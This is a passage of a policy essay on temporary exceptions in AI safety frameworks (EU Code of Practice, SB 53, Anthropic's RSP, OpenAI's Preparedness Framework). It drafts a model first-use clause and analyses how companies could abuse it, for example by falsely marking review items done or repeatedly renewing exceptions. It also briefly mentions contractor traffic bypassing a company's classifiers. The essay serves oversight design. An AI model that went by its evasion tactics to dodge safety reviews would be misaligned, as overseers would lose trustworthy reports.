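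Unlike the SEC's deadlines for small companies, this one held. It is harder to tell whether companies used the year to finish the work. Neither of the Commission's guidance documents requires a company to publish a list of unfinished work or adopt temporary safeguards. The AI Office held technical discussions with companies during the year, so it may know much more than the public does. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties still depended on companies' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

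### California and the companies' own rules

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that under California's SB 53, AI companies design their own risk practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies can check their claims. The report's summary mentions no leniency for the first use of a framework, but the law may still allow some.

Because the law enforces each company's own framework, a company may be able to give itself some leniency by including a first-use exception. If it kept to the exception's limits, it would presumably be complying. Without an exception, admitting that a step is missing could expose the company to a fine, which gives it a reason to reinterpret the step or stay silent. But a company could also write an exception so broad that it could hardly break its own rules.

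Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to keep its practices in line with what it has described in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. The company is supposed to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Each Risk Report must cover the noteworthy deviations since the last one and how they affect the level of risk.

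This rule encourages honesty, because a company that reports a deviation has followed its policy. But it doesn't limit how many safeguards can lapse or for how long, and it doesn't require anyone to approve a deviation in advance. Risk Reports can be six months apart, so with the permitted 30-day gap before publication, the public might not learn of a deviation for about seven months. Anthropic has other checks that could catch problems sooner. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives updates on those reports every quarter. About once a year, the company must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

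Neither a deviation rule nor a first-use exception helps with a gap that nobody knows about. For example, Anthropic could not have written an exception for the contractor traffic that bypassed its classifiers.

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of danger if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information that supports this.

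These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in some ways, but they don't make the provision a first-use exception. The provision depends on what a competitor does, and OpenAI could use it even if its own safeguards were ready. It also has no end date. If the competitor weakened its safeguards further, OpenAI could lower its own again and stay slightly ahead, provided it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

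| Provision | What triggers it | What may be missing | When it ends | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404, new companies | Becoming a public company | Both parts of section 404 | With the second annual report | That both parts are missing |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing the code | Any commitment not yet implemented | 2 August 2026 | No required list of gaps |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | A departure from described practice | Any described safeguard | No fixed date | Noteworthy deviations, usually in the next Risk Report |
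| Preparedness Framework | A competitor's release without comparable safeguards | Part of OpenAI's usual safeguards | No fixed date | That OpenAI has lowered its requirements |

### A model clause

An invented AI company has a 30-item review that staff must complete before releasing a model. Its first-use exception might read as follows:

1. The first time staff use this review to decide on a release, they may leave up to two items unfinished.
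2. They may never leave any of the ten core items unfinished. A change to the core list takes effect only after 90 days.
3. Before the release, staff must put in place and test a temporary safeguard against the danger that each unfinished item covers.
4. The head of internal audit owns the exception and must approve it. The owner may not run the launch or report to anyone who does.
5. The exception ends 45 days after the release decision, and nobody may renew it. If an item is still unfinished, the company must stop accepting new customers for the model until staff finish it.
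6. On the day of the release, the company must publish the unfinished items, the reasons, the temporary safeguards and the end date. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but not the fact that an item is unfinished.

The core list should contain the items the review needs to stop a dangerous release. These would include tests for the most dangerous abilities, a check that the safeguards cover every route to the model, and a working way to cancel the launch.

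The penalty for missing the deadline is mild on purpose. A company is unlikely to withdraw a popular product over an unfinished translation check, and everyone involved would know that. Closing the product to new customers costs money every day, but the company might do it. It could program its sign-up page to close on the 45th day unless the owner confirms that the work is complete.

Suppose each of the 30 items has a 97 percent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are ready is about 40 percent (0.97 to the power of 30). With the exception, the release can go ahead if all ten core items are ready and no more than two of the other 20 are late. The first condition has a 74 percent chance of being met and the second has a 98 percent chance, so the release has about a 72 percent chance of going ahead.

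If staff could leave any two items unfinished, the figure would be 94 percent. The core list therefore still blocks many launches. Rehearsing its ten items first is better than shortening it, as managers will be tempted to do, because a late core item is by far the most likely reason for a delay.

Suppose the company decides on 1 March to release a model with two items unfinished. An outside laboratory has not tested the safeguards in ten less common languages, and customers have no formal way to appeal when the safeguards block a harmless request. As temporary measures, the model refuses requests in those languages, and two employees read every complaint. The exception ends on 15 April.

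The appeals process is ready on 22 March. On 8 April, the laboratory reports that the safeguards fail in two of the ten languages. The company opens the other eight and keeps those two blocked. If staff had recorded the language tests as complete on 1 March, the model would have been answering dangerous requests in both languages for more than five weeks.

### How a company could abuse the clause

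A company could most easily abuse the clause by treating each revision of its review as a first use. If it revised the review as often as Anthropic has revised its policy, it could claim a new exception each time. A public register of exceptions would reveal this if it listed items by what they check rather than by number, because the same language test would appear twice even if the company had reworded it. The clause could also limit each check to one exception across all versions of the review.

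Managers could also combine several checks into one item, so that leaving two items unfinished means skipping eight checks. Comparing the current list with earlier versions would reveal this, if the company keeps the old versions public. Managers might also start treating 28 items as the normal requirement and never plan to finish the other two in time. The dates would reveal this, because staff would have asked for the exception before trying to start the work.

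A temporary safeguard can also fail in practice. For example, the two employees assigned to read complaints may not have time to do so. The owner could test this by sending in a few invented complaints and seeing whether anyone replies.

A company could also avoid the clause by marking all 30 items as done when some are not, so a long record without exceptions could be a warning sign. If each item had a 97 percent chance of being ready, a company would complete all 30 on time in each of five first uses only about once in 100 cases. A company with well-practised staff could do much better than 97 percent, so the record alone does not prove that items were falsely marked as done.

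The owner can find out more by choosing some of the finished items at random and asking for the evidence behind them. If four of 28 supposedly finished items are false, checking three gives only a 38 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking seven raises that to 71 percent. The owner should choose the items after staff have signed the review, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked.
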